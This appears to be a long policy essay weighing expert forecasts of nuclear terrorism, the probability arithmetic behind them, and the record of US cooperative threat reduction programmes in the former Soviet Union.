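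Even if Lieber and Press are completely right that states won't give terrorists a bomb, the overall risk of nuclear terrorism hardly changes, because few of the worried experts expected a state to do so, and this route adds almost nothing to the risk in Bunn's model. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) separates the risk of a handoff from the wider threat in its title. The finding matters more for decisions about war. *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press's policy brief for the Belfer Center, concludes that fear of a transfer can't justify military action against Iran's nuclear programme.

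### Allison's reply

In 2009, Allison answered an earlier version of Mueller's argument. To show that terrorists had the motive, he pointed to what they had attempted as well as achieved. The 1993 World Trade Center bombing killed six people, but Ramzi Yousef, its key operative, had planned to topple one tower onto the other and kill 40,000. In 2002, al-Qaeda announced that it aimed to kill four million Americans.

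Mueller replied that a group can want to kill millions without working on a bomb. His later chapter for the Cato Institute cites files on a computer that al-Qaeda left behind, which showed only $2,000 to $4,000 set aside for research on weapons of mass destruction. Apparently all of it was for crude chemical work, with some possible use for biological weapons. By comparison, Aum Shinrikyo seems to have spent $30 million on nerve gas alone. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, reportedly said that the nuclear effort never went beyond searching the internet. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the CIA team's account of al-Qaeda's programme, unless the programme was real but very small.

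A sceptic could also accept that terrorists wanted mass casualties and still think nuclear terrorism unlikely. Allison emphasised that Brian Jenkins had changed his mind about whether terrorists had this motive. But in *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat* (Jenkins and Lauder, 2016), Jenkins argued that the threat was overblown, while John Lauder, a former CIA official, argued that it was growing.

As evidence that terrorists could build a bomb, Allison reports that Joe Biden, when he was a senator, asked the American nuclear weapons laboratories whether they could make a crude one if they had the material. All three said yes, and they built a device from commercially available components without breaking any US law. This is good evidence that a group could buy the parts, but weak evidence that it could build the bomb, because the laboratories employ some of the most experienced bomb designers in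 the world. Not all weapons experts share Theodore Taylor's confidence, either. The Cato Institute chapter quotes Stephen Younger, a former head of weapons research at Los Alamos, who called the idea of an isolated terrorist group building a bomb "far-fetched at best".

Allison also wrote that the list of 20 tasks "misunderstands probabilistic risk assessment". A group has to complete some of the tasks before it can try to get material, so any group that tries has already completed them. Other tasks are unnecessary, such as having a technically skilled team waiting in the target country. Mueller also assumes that police would hunt for the stolen uranium, although in the 18 early smuggling cases nobody had reported any missing.

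These corrections are reasonable, but they don't produce a high estimate by themselves. If five of the 20 tasks are removed and each remaining task has a one in two chance of success, the chance of completing them all is still only 1 in 32,768. If some groups have already completed the early tasks, an analyst also has to estimate how many groups get that far. The more serious problem is the multiplication itself.

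### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if each one is the chance that a group completes a task after completing all the earlier ones. Mueller tried to choose tasks that had little effect on each other, and then gave them all the same probability. But a group that has already bribed guards, moved uranium across a border and kept the secret for a year is clearly more capable than most, so its chance of keeping the secret for another month is probably much better than one in two.

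Differences in ability between groups can greatly change the result. Suppose that 99 groups out of 100 each have slightly less than a 50 percent chance at each task, and the hundredth has a 90 percent chance. The average for each task is still 50 percent. Yet a group picked at random succeeds about once in 820 attempts instead of once in a million, and almost all the danger comes from the one very able group.

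Mueller conceded that some of his tasks were connected, but noted that connections can also hurt the terrorists. A group that recruits only people it trusts completely will keep its secret better but have fewer skilled people to choose from. He thought that adjusting for these connections would not matter much, since odds a thousand times better than 1 in 3.5 billion are still only 1 in 3.5 million. His reply depends on the assumption that each task has a one in three chance of success. If the chance is one in two, a thousandfold adjustment brings the overall odds to about 1 in 1,000, the level that he had ruled out.

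The result also depends on how many steps the analyst divides the plot into. One of Mueller's tasks is to get uranium that is not fake, not bait in a police sting and not of poor quality, and he says he could have split this into three tasks. With a one-in-two chance of success at each, the estimated chance of the whole plot succeeding would fall from 1 in a million to 1 in 4 million, although the plot would be no harder.

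Bunn's model has only three stages, with chances of success of 20, 40 and 70 percent. Two of these are lower than the one in two Mueller gives each task, but together they give terrorists a 1 in 18 chance. A group facing 20 tasks would need an 87 percent chance at each to match that. Bunn and Mueller therefore disagree mainly about whether a capable group nearly always succeeds at an ordinary task or fails half the time. Too few real attempts are on record to settle this.

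Mueller's calculation also allows the terrorists only one try at each task. A group that can't bribe one guard may approach another, and a team that spoils a component may be able to make a new one. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of succeeding within k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is one half, a second try raises the chance of completing a task from 50 to 75 percent, and a third raises it to 87.5 percent. For 20 independent tasks with these odds, the chance of completing them all rises from about one in a million with one try at each to about one in 315 with two and one in 14 with three.

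| Tries allowed | Odds at one in two per try | Odds at one in three per try |
|---|---|---|
| One at every task | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| Two at every task | 1 in 315 | 1 in 127,000 |
| Three at every task | 1 in 14 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Three at ten tasks, one at the other ten | 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 2 million |

The bottom row is the most realistic, because some failures end the plot. A group can look for another machinist, but it can't try again after an informer has led the police to the workshop. Failure would end the plot in at least half of Mueller's tasks. Allowing retries only where they seem possible improves the terrorists' odds by a factor of about 270 if each attempt at a task has a one in two chance of success, and by about 1,800 if the chance is one in three. This distinction also matters for stolen model weights, because someone with a private copy of a model can ask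 it the same question a thousand times unnoticed, but still risks arrest when buying equipment or recruiting helpers.

Having several routes to a bomb also helps the terrorists, especially if one of them is short. A group that stole a finished weapon would not need to recruit specialists or build anything. If that left seven tasks, each with a one-in-two chance of success, the group's overall chance would be 1 in 128, about 8,000 times higher than on the 20-task route. Mueller answers that the remaining tasks would be much harder, since finished weapons have locks and their owners would soon notice a loss. He is probably right, but an analyst then has to estimate each route separately instead of treating the 20-task route as the whole risk.

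The number of groups matters more when each attempt is more likely to succeed. Allison listed several groups besides al-Qaeda that might try, including Hezbollah, Chechen separatists and Jemaah Islamiyah in Southeast Asia. In *Nuclear Terrorism: Exaggerating the Threat?*, James Moore (2006) found the case of Hezbollah unconvincing, because even Allison's own scenarios had the group acting mostly in self-defence. Mueller could imagine a dozen or so attempts by all groups together. If each had a 1 in a million chance of success, a dozen attempts would be hardly more worrying than one. But at 1 in 3,900 each, the chance of at least one success would be about 1 in 320, which is higher than the 1 in 1,000 that Mueller ruled out.

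### Opponents who adapt

Robert Downes and Christopher Hobbs make a more basic criticism in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*. Mueller and Bunn both used a simple form of event tree, a diagram in which each branch has a probability and the analyst multiplies along the branches. Engineers use event trees to study nuclear reactors and other large systems, where a part such as a valve has a fairly stable failure rate. Terrorists can change their plans when security improves, so their chance of success at each step is harder to treat as fixed.

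Terrorists adapt to defences. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorist groups took more hostages and attempted more assassinations, and about as many people died overall. An analyst who gives each task a fixed probability can't represent this change, and could overrate a new border detector, for example, if smugglers choose another border. But adaptation can also work against the terrorists. Levi wants strong guards to push them towards the black market, where the police can run stings, and Mueller expects governments to learn from every foiled plot which gaps to close.

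Downes and Hobbs also object that event trees require analysts to assume what they are trying to find out. To estimate how likely a group is to try the black market, an analyst needs to know the group's overall strategy, including how it rates its chances at every later stage. The US National Research Council made this objection in 2008 to the government's model of bioterrorism, arguing that adversaries' choices should be outputs of the analysis. Event trees also put the tasks in a fixed order and treat all groups as alike, although Aum Shinrikyo was a rich cult in a well-policed country and al-Qaeda often operated where the police were weak or absent.

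This criticism applies as much to Bunn's 29 percent as to Mueller's one in a million. It shows that neither man had good grounds for a precise figure, not that the risk is high. Mueller's general point, that a long plot is much harder to carry out than any one of its steps, doesn't depend on the arithmetic.

The choice of estimate affects how much spending on prevention is justified. If an attack would cost $4 trillion, as Bunn estimated, a dozen attempts with a 1 in a million chance of success each carry an expected loss of about $46 million. At 1 in 3,900 each, the expected loss is about $12 billion, enough to justify a substantial security programme. Mueller supported the cheaper precautions anyway, including paying to lock up Russian nuclear material, keeping reliable inventories so that owners would notice a theft, and improving the science of tracing a bomb to its source. He objected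 most strongly to the war in Iraq, which he regarded as an anti-proliferation effort that had killed well over 100,000 people.

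## How have the nuclear terrorism forecasts held up?

Terrorists have never exploded a nuclear bomb, although Allison twice estimated that an attack within about a decade was more likely than not. The absence of attacks is strong evidence against the most alarming forecasts but much weaker evidence against moderate ones, because with a risk of 20 percent a decade, most decades would pass without an attack.

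### Allison's two forecasts

Allison bet on his 2004 forecast against sceptical colleagues, staking $51 to their $49 that terrorists would carry out a nuclear attack before 31 December 2014. Those stakes are fair for someone who believes the chance is 51 percent. Allison lost the bets and was happy to lose them.

Allison still kept his estimate, and in 2018 he put the odds of an attack somewhere in the world before the end of 2024 at "51 percent or higher". He acknowledged that the United States and its partners had killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders and that governments had secured or removed a great deal of nuclear material. But he also pointed to Pakistan's plans to deploy small battlefield nuclear weapons near the Indian border, the collapse of nuclear security cooperation between the United States and Russia after 2014, and above all North Korea. North Korea had sold Syria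 the means to build a reactor that could produce plutonium, and the United States did little to punish it after Israel destroyed the reactor in 2007. Allison concluded that efforts to prevent an attack had sped up but had fallen further behind the threat.

The second decade also passed without an attack. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) confirmed that none had occurred by the time it was written, and none occurred in the rest of 2024.

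The failure of Allison's 2018 forecast is harder to excuse than that of his 2004 forecast. The 2004 forecast applied only if governments took no significant new preventive measures, and they then took many. He had already weighed those measures when he made the 2018 forecast, so they can't explain its failure.

### The Lugar survey

Senator Richard Lugar, who co-wrote the 1991 law that funded the securing of Soviet weapons, sent 132 questionnaires to experts in late 2004 and early 2005 and got 85 back, including one from Allison. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports their forecasts for four kinds of attack over the next ten years. Booker and her co-authors found that none of the four had happened by the time they wrote.

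| Attack within ten years | Median estimate | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion in an attack anywhere in the world | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 15% | 30.5% |
| Dirty bomb that affects a major part of a city | 40% | 39.8% |

The 29 percent figure for a nuclear attack covers attacks by governments as well as terrorists, though later writers often quoted it as the risk of nuclear terrorism. When Lugar asked which attacker was more likely, 79 percent of respondents chose terrorists, so their estimate for terrorists alone would have been somewhat lower.

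The answers behind the average also varied enormously. One respondent put the ten-year nuclear risk at zero and four put it at 100 percent. About 16 percent of the answers fell between 50 and 59 percent, compared with roughly 1 percent in each neighbouring band. Booker and colleagues infer that many respondents wrote 50 percent, a common answer from people who have no idea. They also estimated that the type of weapon and the length of time in the question explained only 8 percent of the variation in all the attack forecasts. Most of the rest presumably came from differences between the experts, so a policymaker's picture of the risk depended mainly on which experts they asked.

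The four people who were certain of an attack were wrong. A single ten-year outcome can't show much about the others, but Lugar also asked how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons, which is a better test. The median forecast was two new nuclear states in five years, four in ten and six in twenty. Only North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006, became one in those twenty years. This fits Carl Bialik's argument in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2005 that arms experts tend to overstate risk because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. The experts' overestimate for states doesn't prove that they were too pessimistic about terrorists, but it is a reason to discount their estimates.

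Lugar warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but most people who used it ignored the warning. Booker and her co-authors found 119 documents that cited it, only 14 of which criticised its methods or results. Some retellings also changed the numbers. Lugar wrote that the combined risk of all four kinds of attack might be as high as 70 percent over ten years. An appendix by Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) lists a news article from the environmental group Bellona whose headline gave 70 percent as the chance of "a Nuclear Terrorist Act".

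### How much two quiet decades prove

Allison defended his estimate by comparing it to a coin with a 51 percent chance of landing heads. A statistician would learn very little from a single tails, which comes up 49 percent of the time. Allison wrote that it would take a lifetime of decades without a nuclear terrorist attack to show that his estimate was wrong.

One lost toss is weak evidence, but the coin comparison assumes a 51 percent chance of heads, which is what the sceptics dispute. Suppose someone in 2004 thought it equally likely that the risk of an attack was 51 percent a decade or close to zero. A decade without an attack has a 49 percent chance on the first view and almost a 100 percent chance on the second. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence, this person's belief in the first view should fall from 50 to 33 percent after one such decade.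 Two such decades have a 24 percent chance on the first view (0.49 × 0.49), so belief in it should then fall to about 19 percent (0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 1)).

The table shows the same calculation for other forecasts. Each row starts from even odds between its forecast and a risk close to zero.

| Forecast | Chance of two quiet decades | Belief in the forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year (Garwin) | 1% | 1% |
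| 51% a decade (Allison) | 24% | 19% |
| 29% a decade (average in Lugar's survey) | 50% | 33% |
| 20% a decade (median in Lugar's survey) | 64% | 39% |
| 10% a decade | 81% | 45% |
| 1% a decade | 98% | Just under 50% |

Garwin's 2007 estimate has held up worst. If it were correct, the chance of no attack would have been about 2 percent, even counting only the 17 full years from 2008 through 2024. The absence of an attack is also evidence against Allison's estimate, but doesn't refute it. By the survey average, two decades without an attack were as likely as not. The record is barely enough to distinguish a risk of 10 percent a decade from no risk.

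People who start with different beliefs can update correctly on the same evidence and still disagree. Someone who was 90 percent sure of Allison's view in 2004 should still be 68 percent sure after two decades without an attack, while someone who gave it a 10 percent chance should now give it less than 3 percent. Starting from 50 percent, belief in Allison's figure would fall to 19 percent after two such decades and below 5 percent only after five, so his remark about a lifetime was roughly right for anyone who wants near-certainty. But governments have to set budgets long before then, and for them a fall from 50 to 19 percent is a large change.

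Booker and her co-authors tried a different update that started from the whole spread of answers in Lugar's survey. The average ten-year estimate fell only from 29.2 to 23.2 percent. They offer this purely as an illustration, since they doubt the survey is good enough to start from.

All these calculations assume that the risk stayed the same for twenty years. If governments reduced it during that time, the early forecasts could have been right when they were made.

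### Beating the odds or changing them

The title of Allison's 2018 article, "Nuclear Terrorism: Did We Beat the Odds or Change Them?", suggests two explanations for the absence of an attack: the risk stayed high and the world was lucky, or prevention made an attack less likely. Mueller would add a third, that the odds were never high.

The absence of attacks doesn't show whether the risk was always low or prevention lowered it. If the risk was always 1 percent a decade, the chance of two decades without an attack was 98 percent. If the risk would have been 51 percent a decade but prevention cut it to 1 percent, the chance was also 98 percent. The two cases call for very different policies, but more years without an attack won't help distinguish them.

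Events short of an explosion are a better test of the forecasts. Bunn's worked example implies 12 attempts over two decades to get a weapon or enough material for one. At a 20 percent chance each, two or three should succeed. The chance of no explosion in that time is about 50 percent, so the lack of one doesn't count against his numbers. But the chance that no group acquires a weapon or the material is only 7 percent (0.8 to the twelfth power), and no such acquisition has come to light. A group might have kept one secret, and al-Qaeda was much weaker for most of this period than when Bunn wrote. Even so, the lack of known acquisitions suggests that there were fewer serious attempts than he assumed, or that they were less competent.

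Dirty bombs spread radioactive material with ordinary explosives and need no fissile material, so better security for uranium and plutonium can't explain why nobody has used one on a city. The experts in Lugar's survey thought this attack the most likely of the four, and in 2018 Allison still considered it a matter of "when, not if". If the chance of an attack were 40 percent a decade, there would still be a 36 percent chance of two decades without one, so the forecast may have been sound and the lack of attacks due to chance. But anyone who thinks that access to material is the main barrier to nuclear terrorism has to explain why terrorists have made so little use of material that is much easier to get.

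In explaining why there has been no nuclear attack, Allison now puts less weight on access than he did in his book. He treats it as part of a larger puzzle, which is why no terrorist attack killed more than 100 people in the United States in the 16 years after 11 September 2001. Anyone willing to bet on that after the attacks, he writes, could have got odds of a thousand to one. He argues that more people had a motive, but the ability to organise such attacks stayed rare. American forces had struck at least seven Muslim-majority countries and given thousands of people a reason for revenge, but al-Qaeda depended on a few unusually able people. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed planned the September 11 attacks so well that intelligence professionals gave the operation an "A". The group's later advances in bomb-making seem to be the work of one man, Ibrahim al-Asiri, who made the bombs for failed plots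 against aircraft in 2009 and 2010.

This explanation partly supports both sides. Counterterrorism forces lowered the odds of an attack by capturing or killing much of the talent and destroying the camps that would have trained more. But if skilled organisers were always so rare, the odds were probably lower than Allison thought in 2004, even at sites with poor locks. He doesn't say how much each factor contributed, and he admits he is unsure whether analysts understand the basics of the problem. The same uncertainty affects forecasts of AI-enabled attacks, which depend on whether a capable model can supply the skills that such groups lack.

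### Whether any number is meaningful

In *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, Downes and Hobbs reject any figure for the likelihood of nuclear terrorism. The expert estimates in the paper span nine orders of magnitude, from one in three billion a year to more than one in two.

That comparison exaggerates the disagreement, because the figures measure different things. Allison's "more likely than not" referred to a decade, not a year. Mueller's one in 3.5 billion was the chance that a single plot would succeed, and his firmer claim was only that the chance was well below one in a thousand. Allison's 51 percent is still more than 500 times higher than that, a gap far too wide for a policymaker to simply choose a midpoint.

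Their explanation for the spread is more persuasive than the figure. They borrow three categories of risk from the risk scholar John Adams. People manage some risks by instinct, as when they pull a hand away from a flame. Other risks, such as cholera, are visible only through science, and specialists can measure them because there are many cases to study. Adams calls the third kind "virtual" risks. These have so few relevant cases that experts fall back on their convictions, and their estimates vary widely.

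Analysts normally estimate the chance of something that has never happened by starting from the known frequency of similar events and adjusting. Downes and Hobbs argue that this doesn't work for nuclear terrorism, however skilled the analyst, because the similar events are too few and too different. For example, Bunn's estimate of how often a black-market purchase would succeed drew on two groups, al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, which had both failed.

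They are right about low probabilities, because an analyst could not tell from the record whether the risk is 5 percent a decade or one in a million. But they go too far in treating every number as equally meaningless, since twenty years without an attack are very hard to reconcile with a constant risk of 20 percent a year. A forecast with a number and a date can at least be shown to be badly wrong, and Allison deserves credit for making two. He also conceded in 2018 that he might have "slipped from analysis to advocacy".

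The most thorough recent official review reached a much less alarming conclusion than Allison did. At Congress's request, a US National Academies committee studied the risk for 18 months with access to classified information. The committee did not foresee an imminent nuclear terrorist attack and described the threat as low probability and high consequence (National Academies, 2024). It believed that prevention had lowered the odds, and credited deterrence, arms control and counterterrorism for the good record.

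The committee warns in its summary that the number of groups with a motive is probably growing, although a group could still get a bomb only if a state helped it, or if a state or its controls failed. It also warns that success can persuade governments that the threat is no longer real and lead them to move money and attention elsewhere. Whether that would be a mistake depends on whether prevention kept the world safe or the risk was always tiny.

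## What did cooperative threat reduction achieve?

The largest effort to prevent nuclear theft began as the Soviet Union was collapsing. About 22,000 tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons meant for battlefields, were in 14 of the 15 republics that became independent states. Another 3,200 strategic weapons, most of them on missiles aimed at American cities, were in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Allison recalls that in December 1991 a television interviewer asked Dick Cheney, then US defence secretary, what would happen to the weapons. Cheney replied that if the Soviets did an excellent job and kept control of 99 percent of their weapons, they could still lose as many as 250.

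Cheney's number is 1 percent of 25,000, so it illustrates the size of the problem and isn't a forecast. In the next 25 years, nobody found a loose nuclear weapon. Allison gives much of the credit to cooperative threat reduction, the American programme that paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The programme got rid of a great many weapons, but it is much less clear whether it is the reason terrorists never got one.

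### The law and the money

A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 made American politicians worry about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. That November, Congress passed a law proposed by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. It let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million of its budget helping the Soviet Union and its successor states move and store weapons safely, destroy them, and set up safeguards against their spread. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, Nunn warned that the world was about to see either the greatest destruction of nuclear weapons in history or the greatest proliferation.

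At first the Pentagon mostly bought equipment such as cranes, cutting tools and vehicles for the recipient countries. Later it hired American contractors to do much of the work, according to *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Energy and State departments took over parts of the effort starting in 1997. By 2013, the agencies together were spending about $1.65 billion a year, some of it outside the former Soviet Union.

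The table adds up the Congressional Research Service figures for the main jobs. The rows cover different periods, so they can't be added together.

| Job | What the money paid for | US funding |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminating missiles, bombers and submarines | Dismantling in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus | $2.4 billion, 1993–2015 |
| Moving warheads | Safer railcars, armoured blankets, emergency vehicles | $0.4 billion, 1992–2011 |
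| Guarding warheads and naval fuel | Fences, alarms and inventory systems at military sites | $1.9 billion, 1995–2012 |
| Storing material from dismantled warheads | A fortified store at Mayak in Russia, and containers | $0.5 billion, 1992–2001 |
| Guarding and counting other fissile material | Upgrades at weapons-complex and civilian sites | $1.2 billion, 2002–2012 |
| Destroying Russian chemical weapons | Mainly a destruction plant at Shchuch'ye | About $1 billion |
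| Reducing biological threats | Safer laboratories, disease surveillance | $2.4 billion, 1997–2015 |

### Sending the weapons back

The programme deserves little credit for the return of the tactical weapons, which were the most portable and so the most worrying. Soviet and then Russian troops had brought the last of them back to Russia by May 1992, a month before the United States and Russia signed the agreement that governed the aid.

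The programme played a much larger role in removing the strategic weapons. If Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had kept the missiles and bombers on their soil, they would have been the third-, fourth- and eighth-largest nuclear powers. By 1994 all three had agreed to give up every nuclear weapon, and the Congressional Research Service says the promise of American money and technical help contributed to those decisions. More than half of the programme's early funding then went on taking apart missiles, launchers, submarines and bombers.

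Moving the warheads was dangerous because a train is easier to attack than a bunker. The Pentagon supplied containers, armoured blankets and better railcars for the journeys. A budget document from the programme's last years in Russia describes about 48 trainloads, carrying 1,000 to 1,500 warheads in total, going to safer stores or dismantlement plants.

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) gives the official results as of the end of May 2013, shortly before most of this work in Russia stopped.

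| | Number in about 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 57% |
| Land-based long-range missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 63% |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 60% |
| Mobile missile launchers | 442 | 197 | 45% |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 74% |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 69% |
| Nuclear test tunnels and holes | 194 | 194 | 100% |

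The official percentages are higher because they are measured against targets for 2018 instead of the original stock. The official figure for warheads is 82 percent, according to the table that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduces. "Deactivated" means only that a warhead is no longer deployed, and a warhead in storage can still be stolen. Russia had also promised to cut its forces under an arms control treaty, so it would presumably have scrapped some of these missiles without help, though more slowly.

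### Guarding and counting the material

Dismantling a warhead leaves behind its highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the material a terrorist would most want. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) cites a 2013 estimate that Russia still had at least 617 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 120 tonnes of plutonium. A bomb might take as little as 25 kilograms of the uranium or 8 kilograms of the plutonium, so Russia had enough for tens of thousands of bombs.

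The Energy Department improved the buildings in two rounds. The first was quick and simple, adding stronger doors and windows, locks, fences, and barriers that could stop a vehicle at the gate. The department designed the second round for each site. It included cameras, central alarm stations and electronic passes, and sometimes involved moving the guards closer or the material into fewer buildings.

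Fences and doors work against outsiders, but an employee with a pass can walk through them. The programme therefore also put seals on containers to show whether anyone had opened them, and installed measuring equipment and databases so that staff knew how much material each building held and where it was. In the early smuggling cases, staff couldn't tell that uranium was missing because they didn't know how much they had.

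Some of the security upgrades went quickly. The Energy Department finished its work at 11 stores of naval reactor fuel by the end of 2004, and at 25 sites of Russia's missile forces in October 2007, nearly two years early. Presidents Bush and Putin had agreed in 2005 to speed up the work at warhead stores, and the Congressional Research Service reports that extra money and better Russian cooperation followed.

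### Removing it altogether

Where a site has no good reason to hold bomb material, removing it is better than guarding it, because nobody has to keep the site secure afterwards. In the best-known removal, Project Sapphire in 1994, the United States flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a factory in Kazakhstan with the Kazakh government's consent.

A later case in Ukraine shows why speed can matter. Ukraine gave up its Soviet warheads in the 1990s but kept civilian stocks of weapons-usable material. In 2010 it still had enough for about 15 bombs, at sites including Sevastopol in Crimea and Kharkiv in the east. President Obama had just started a series of Nuclear Security Summits, where heads of government were expected to have something to announce. American officials used this deadline, along with inducements and pressure, to get the material removed. At the second summit,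 in 2012, President Viktor Yanukovych announced that all of it had left the country. Two years later he had lost power, Russia had seized Crimea, and armed groups were taking over government buildings in eastern Ukraine.

The removal eliminated a risk that nobody had foreseen in 2010, and by 2014 it would have been too late to arrange. But Allison goes too far in writing that, without the removal, those groups would have had the means to make nuclear bombs. They would first have had to seize the right laboratories, and would then still have needed to build a bomb. The material in Sevastopol would probably have gone to Russia, which had plenty of its own.

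Allison counts 52 states with weapons-usable material in 1991, 38 in 2009 and 24 by the last summit in 2016. Much of the decline came from a separate worldwide Energy Department programme that started in 2004. It returned uranium fuel from research reactors to the United States or Russia, and converted reactors to run on fuel that is useless for weapons. By 2015 it had removed 4,100 kilograms of uranium and plutonium.

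That is less than 1 percent of what Russia holds. But because the weakest sites matter most in Bunn's model, emptying a poorly guarded reactor hall could reduce the risk more than taking the same amount of material from a large, well-guarded store.

### Employing the scientists

Soviet weapons scientists had enjoyed high pay and prestige, many of them in closed cities that outsiders needed permission to enter. In the 1990s, some lost their jobs and others went unpaid for months. American officials feared that these scientists would sell their knowledge to another country. The biological programme alone had employed an estimated 60,000 people at more than 50 sites.

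The State and Energy departments responded with short-term grants that paid weapons scientists to do civilian research or helped them move into private companies. The effect of the grants is harder to judge than anything on the scorecard, because a scientist still knows how to make a weapon when a grant ends, and nobody can say how many would have sold their skills without one. After 2001 the grants gave way to joint research and to training in laboratory security, including how to spot a colleague who might be a threat.

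### What went wrong

The most embarrassing failure was a factory for destroying rocket fuel. Russia asked for help disposing of 30,000 tonnes of fuel from missiles it was scrapping, and a larger quantity of the oxidiser that burns with it. The original plan was to provide incinerators, but the Pentagon later agreed to build plants that would turn the chemicals into commercial products. In February 2002, Russian officials told the Pentagon that their commercial space programme had used the fuel to launch rockets.

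By July 2002 the United States had spent $95.5 million on plants to dispose of Russian rocket fuel, but they had no fuel to process, and it was paying about $197,000 a month to maintain the main one. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002) attributes the loss to the agreements, which didn't require Russia to hand over the fuel, gave American officials too little access to check on it and provided no remedy if Russia broke its word. Officials could have foreseen the problem, because in September 1993, a few weeks after the two countries signed the agreement behind the disposal project, they signed another that let Russia sell foreign customers space launches, which could use the fuel.

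A second project, for destroying solid rocket motors, never got beyond the design stage. The two failures together cost nearly $200 million, and GAO found that key oversight posts at the Pentagon had been vacant from 1998 to 2003. The waste was only about 4 percent of the $5 billion or more that Congress had authorised for the Pentagon's programme by then, and it did little harm to security, because fuel burned in a space launch can't power a missile.

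Lack of access was a more serious problem. The United States paid for the storage facility at Mayak, which can hold the material from 25,000 warheads. After more than ten years of talks, Russia still hadn't agreed to let Americans monitor the loading, so the Pentagon couldn't confirm that Russia would use the building as intended. In 2003, GAO blamed slow progress across the programme on Russia's refusal to open many of its sites. Russia never allowed work at major facilities in three closed cities that had produced material for weapons, and it also kept the Americans out of several military biological laboratories.

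Russia had reasons to limit American access. Any country would hesitate to show a former enemy where it keeps its warheads and how it guards them, and Russian officials complained that they got no similar access to American sites. Some American analysts thought the complaint was fair, especially once Russia could afford to pay for more of the work itself. But the limits left Americans with the least information about some of the most important sites.

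There were also doubts about whether the improvements would last. American teams rated 25 Russian sites on things such as staff training, spare parts and regular testing. Between 2010 and the last assessments, mostly in 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings rose by about half and the number of low ones fell by about half, but many sites still had low scores. Some of the cameras and monitors from the early years were already obsolete, and one site had not yet received several kilometres of fence with guard towers and sensors.

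### The end of cooperation, and what is left

The agreement that had governed the programme since 1992 expired in June 2013. Russia's defence ministry dropped out, which ended the joint work on missiles and warheads. The Energy Department expected to continue at other sites until 2018, but in December 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Ukraine, Russia stopped nearly all the rest. At one site, the Americans had set aside $1 million to move the guards closer to the material and $300,000 for new alarm software, but Russia ended cooperation before signing the contracts.

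Congress has since largely barred the Energy Department from paying for new work in Russia. A few exchanges survived, including one with Russia's civilian nuclear regulator on security rules. When GAO looked into Russian nuclear security again in 2018 and 2019, the Russian government refused its request for interviews. American officials and experts said they knew little about conditions at the sites. Independent experts thought Russia was probably still keeping outsiders out, but they doubted that it was protecting the material well enough from its own employees.

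After the break with Russia, the programme continued mainly as work on disease. The Pentagon requested $358.5 million for 2016, including about $265 million for biological work, much of it for safer laboratories and outbreak detection in Africa, Asia and the Middle East. American security work at Russian nuclear sites does not seem to have resumed by late 2026. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, had also let American inspectors see part of Russia's arsenal, but only its deployed strategic forces and not its stores of uranium and plutonium.

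### Did it prevent an attack?

The argument that cooperative threat reduction made a nuclear attack less likely begins with the 1990s, when everything a nuclear plot needs seemed to be available at once. Russia had vast amounts of bomb material, weak security and desperate employees. Bunn and colleagues refer to multiple cases in which someone stole kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. There were also potential buyers, since Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get nuclear weapons, and terrorist teams, apparently Chechen, scouted Russian warhead stores. American money then helped to cut off the supply of material. If getting the material is the main barrier to making a bomb, as Bunn and colleagues argue, this must have made an attack less likely.

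The timing of the upgrades weakens this account. According to an early audit, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the Energy Department had identified 332 buildings in the former Soviet Union that needed security systems, and by February 2000 it had installed them in 113. Most of those held only small amounts of weapons-usable material. The upgrades at naval warhead stores weren't complete until 2009. So for most of a decade, while Russia was at its poorest, most of the material lacked the new security systems. Yet no terrorist group is known to have obtained enough of it for a bomb. A sceptic such as Mueller would say that a lack of serious interest or skill must have stopped terrorists instead.

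One bad decade without a disaster can't settle how great the danger was, though, since even Bunn's rather alarming inputs made a decade without an attack more likely than not. The early 1990s may have been as dangerous as people feared, and the world may have been lucky until security improved.

The best way to test whether the upgrades reduced theft would be to compare thefts at each site before and after the work. Sites were upgraded in different years, so if the upgrades worked, thefts should have fallen first at the sites that got them first. If thefts fell everywhere at the same time, a better explanation would be Russia's economic recovery, which meant guards and scientists were getting paid again. The sites that Russia kept closed to the Americans could serve as a comparison group.

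Nobody outside Russia has the data to show whether the upgrades reduced thefts, and the data might mislead anyway. The upgrades let sites count their material and notice losses they could have missed before, so recorded thefts might rise even as real ones fell.

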